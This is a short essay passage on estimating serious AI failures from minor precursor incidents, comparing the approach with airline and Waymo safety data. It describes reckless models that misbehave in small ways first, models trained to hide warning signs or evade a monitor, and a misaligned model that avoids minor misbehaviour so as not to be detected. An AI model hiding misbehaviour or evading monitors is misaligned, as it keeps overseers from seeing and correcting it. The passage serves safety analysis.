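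Minor events, or precursors, can be used to estimate the risk of serious ones when both have the same causes and differ mainly in luck. This is reasonably true of a reckless model that will do almost anything to finish a task, since it will usually be reckless in small matters before a large one. The estimate becomes less reliable when a new model changes the share of minor events that turn serious. There was a similar difference in driving, where Waymo's ratio of minor to serious crashes was not the same as that of human drivers.

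A warning sign can also become less reliable because of how the developer responds to it. If a company trains its models to stop producing the sign, the sign may disappear while its cause remains. Airlines don't face this problem when they repair a faulty sensor, because the sensor doesn't learn to hide the fault. When Anthropic adapted its new real-time monitor for use in training, it modified the monitor so that models would not learn to evade it.

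The inference fails completely for a misaligned model that waits for a good opportunity. Such a model would avoid minor misbehaviour because it might give the model away, so a falling count of precursors could mean either that models were becoming safer or that they were becoming more careful to avoid detection.
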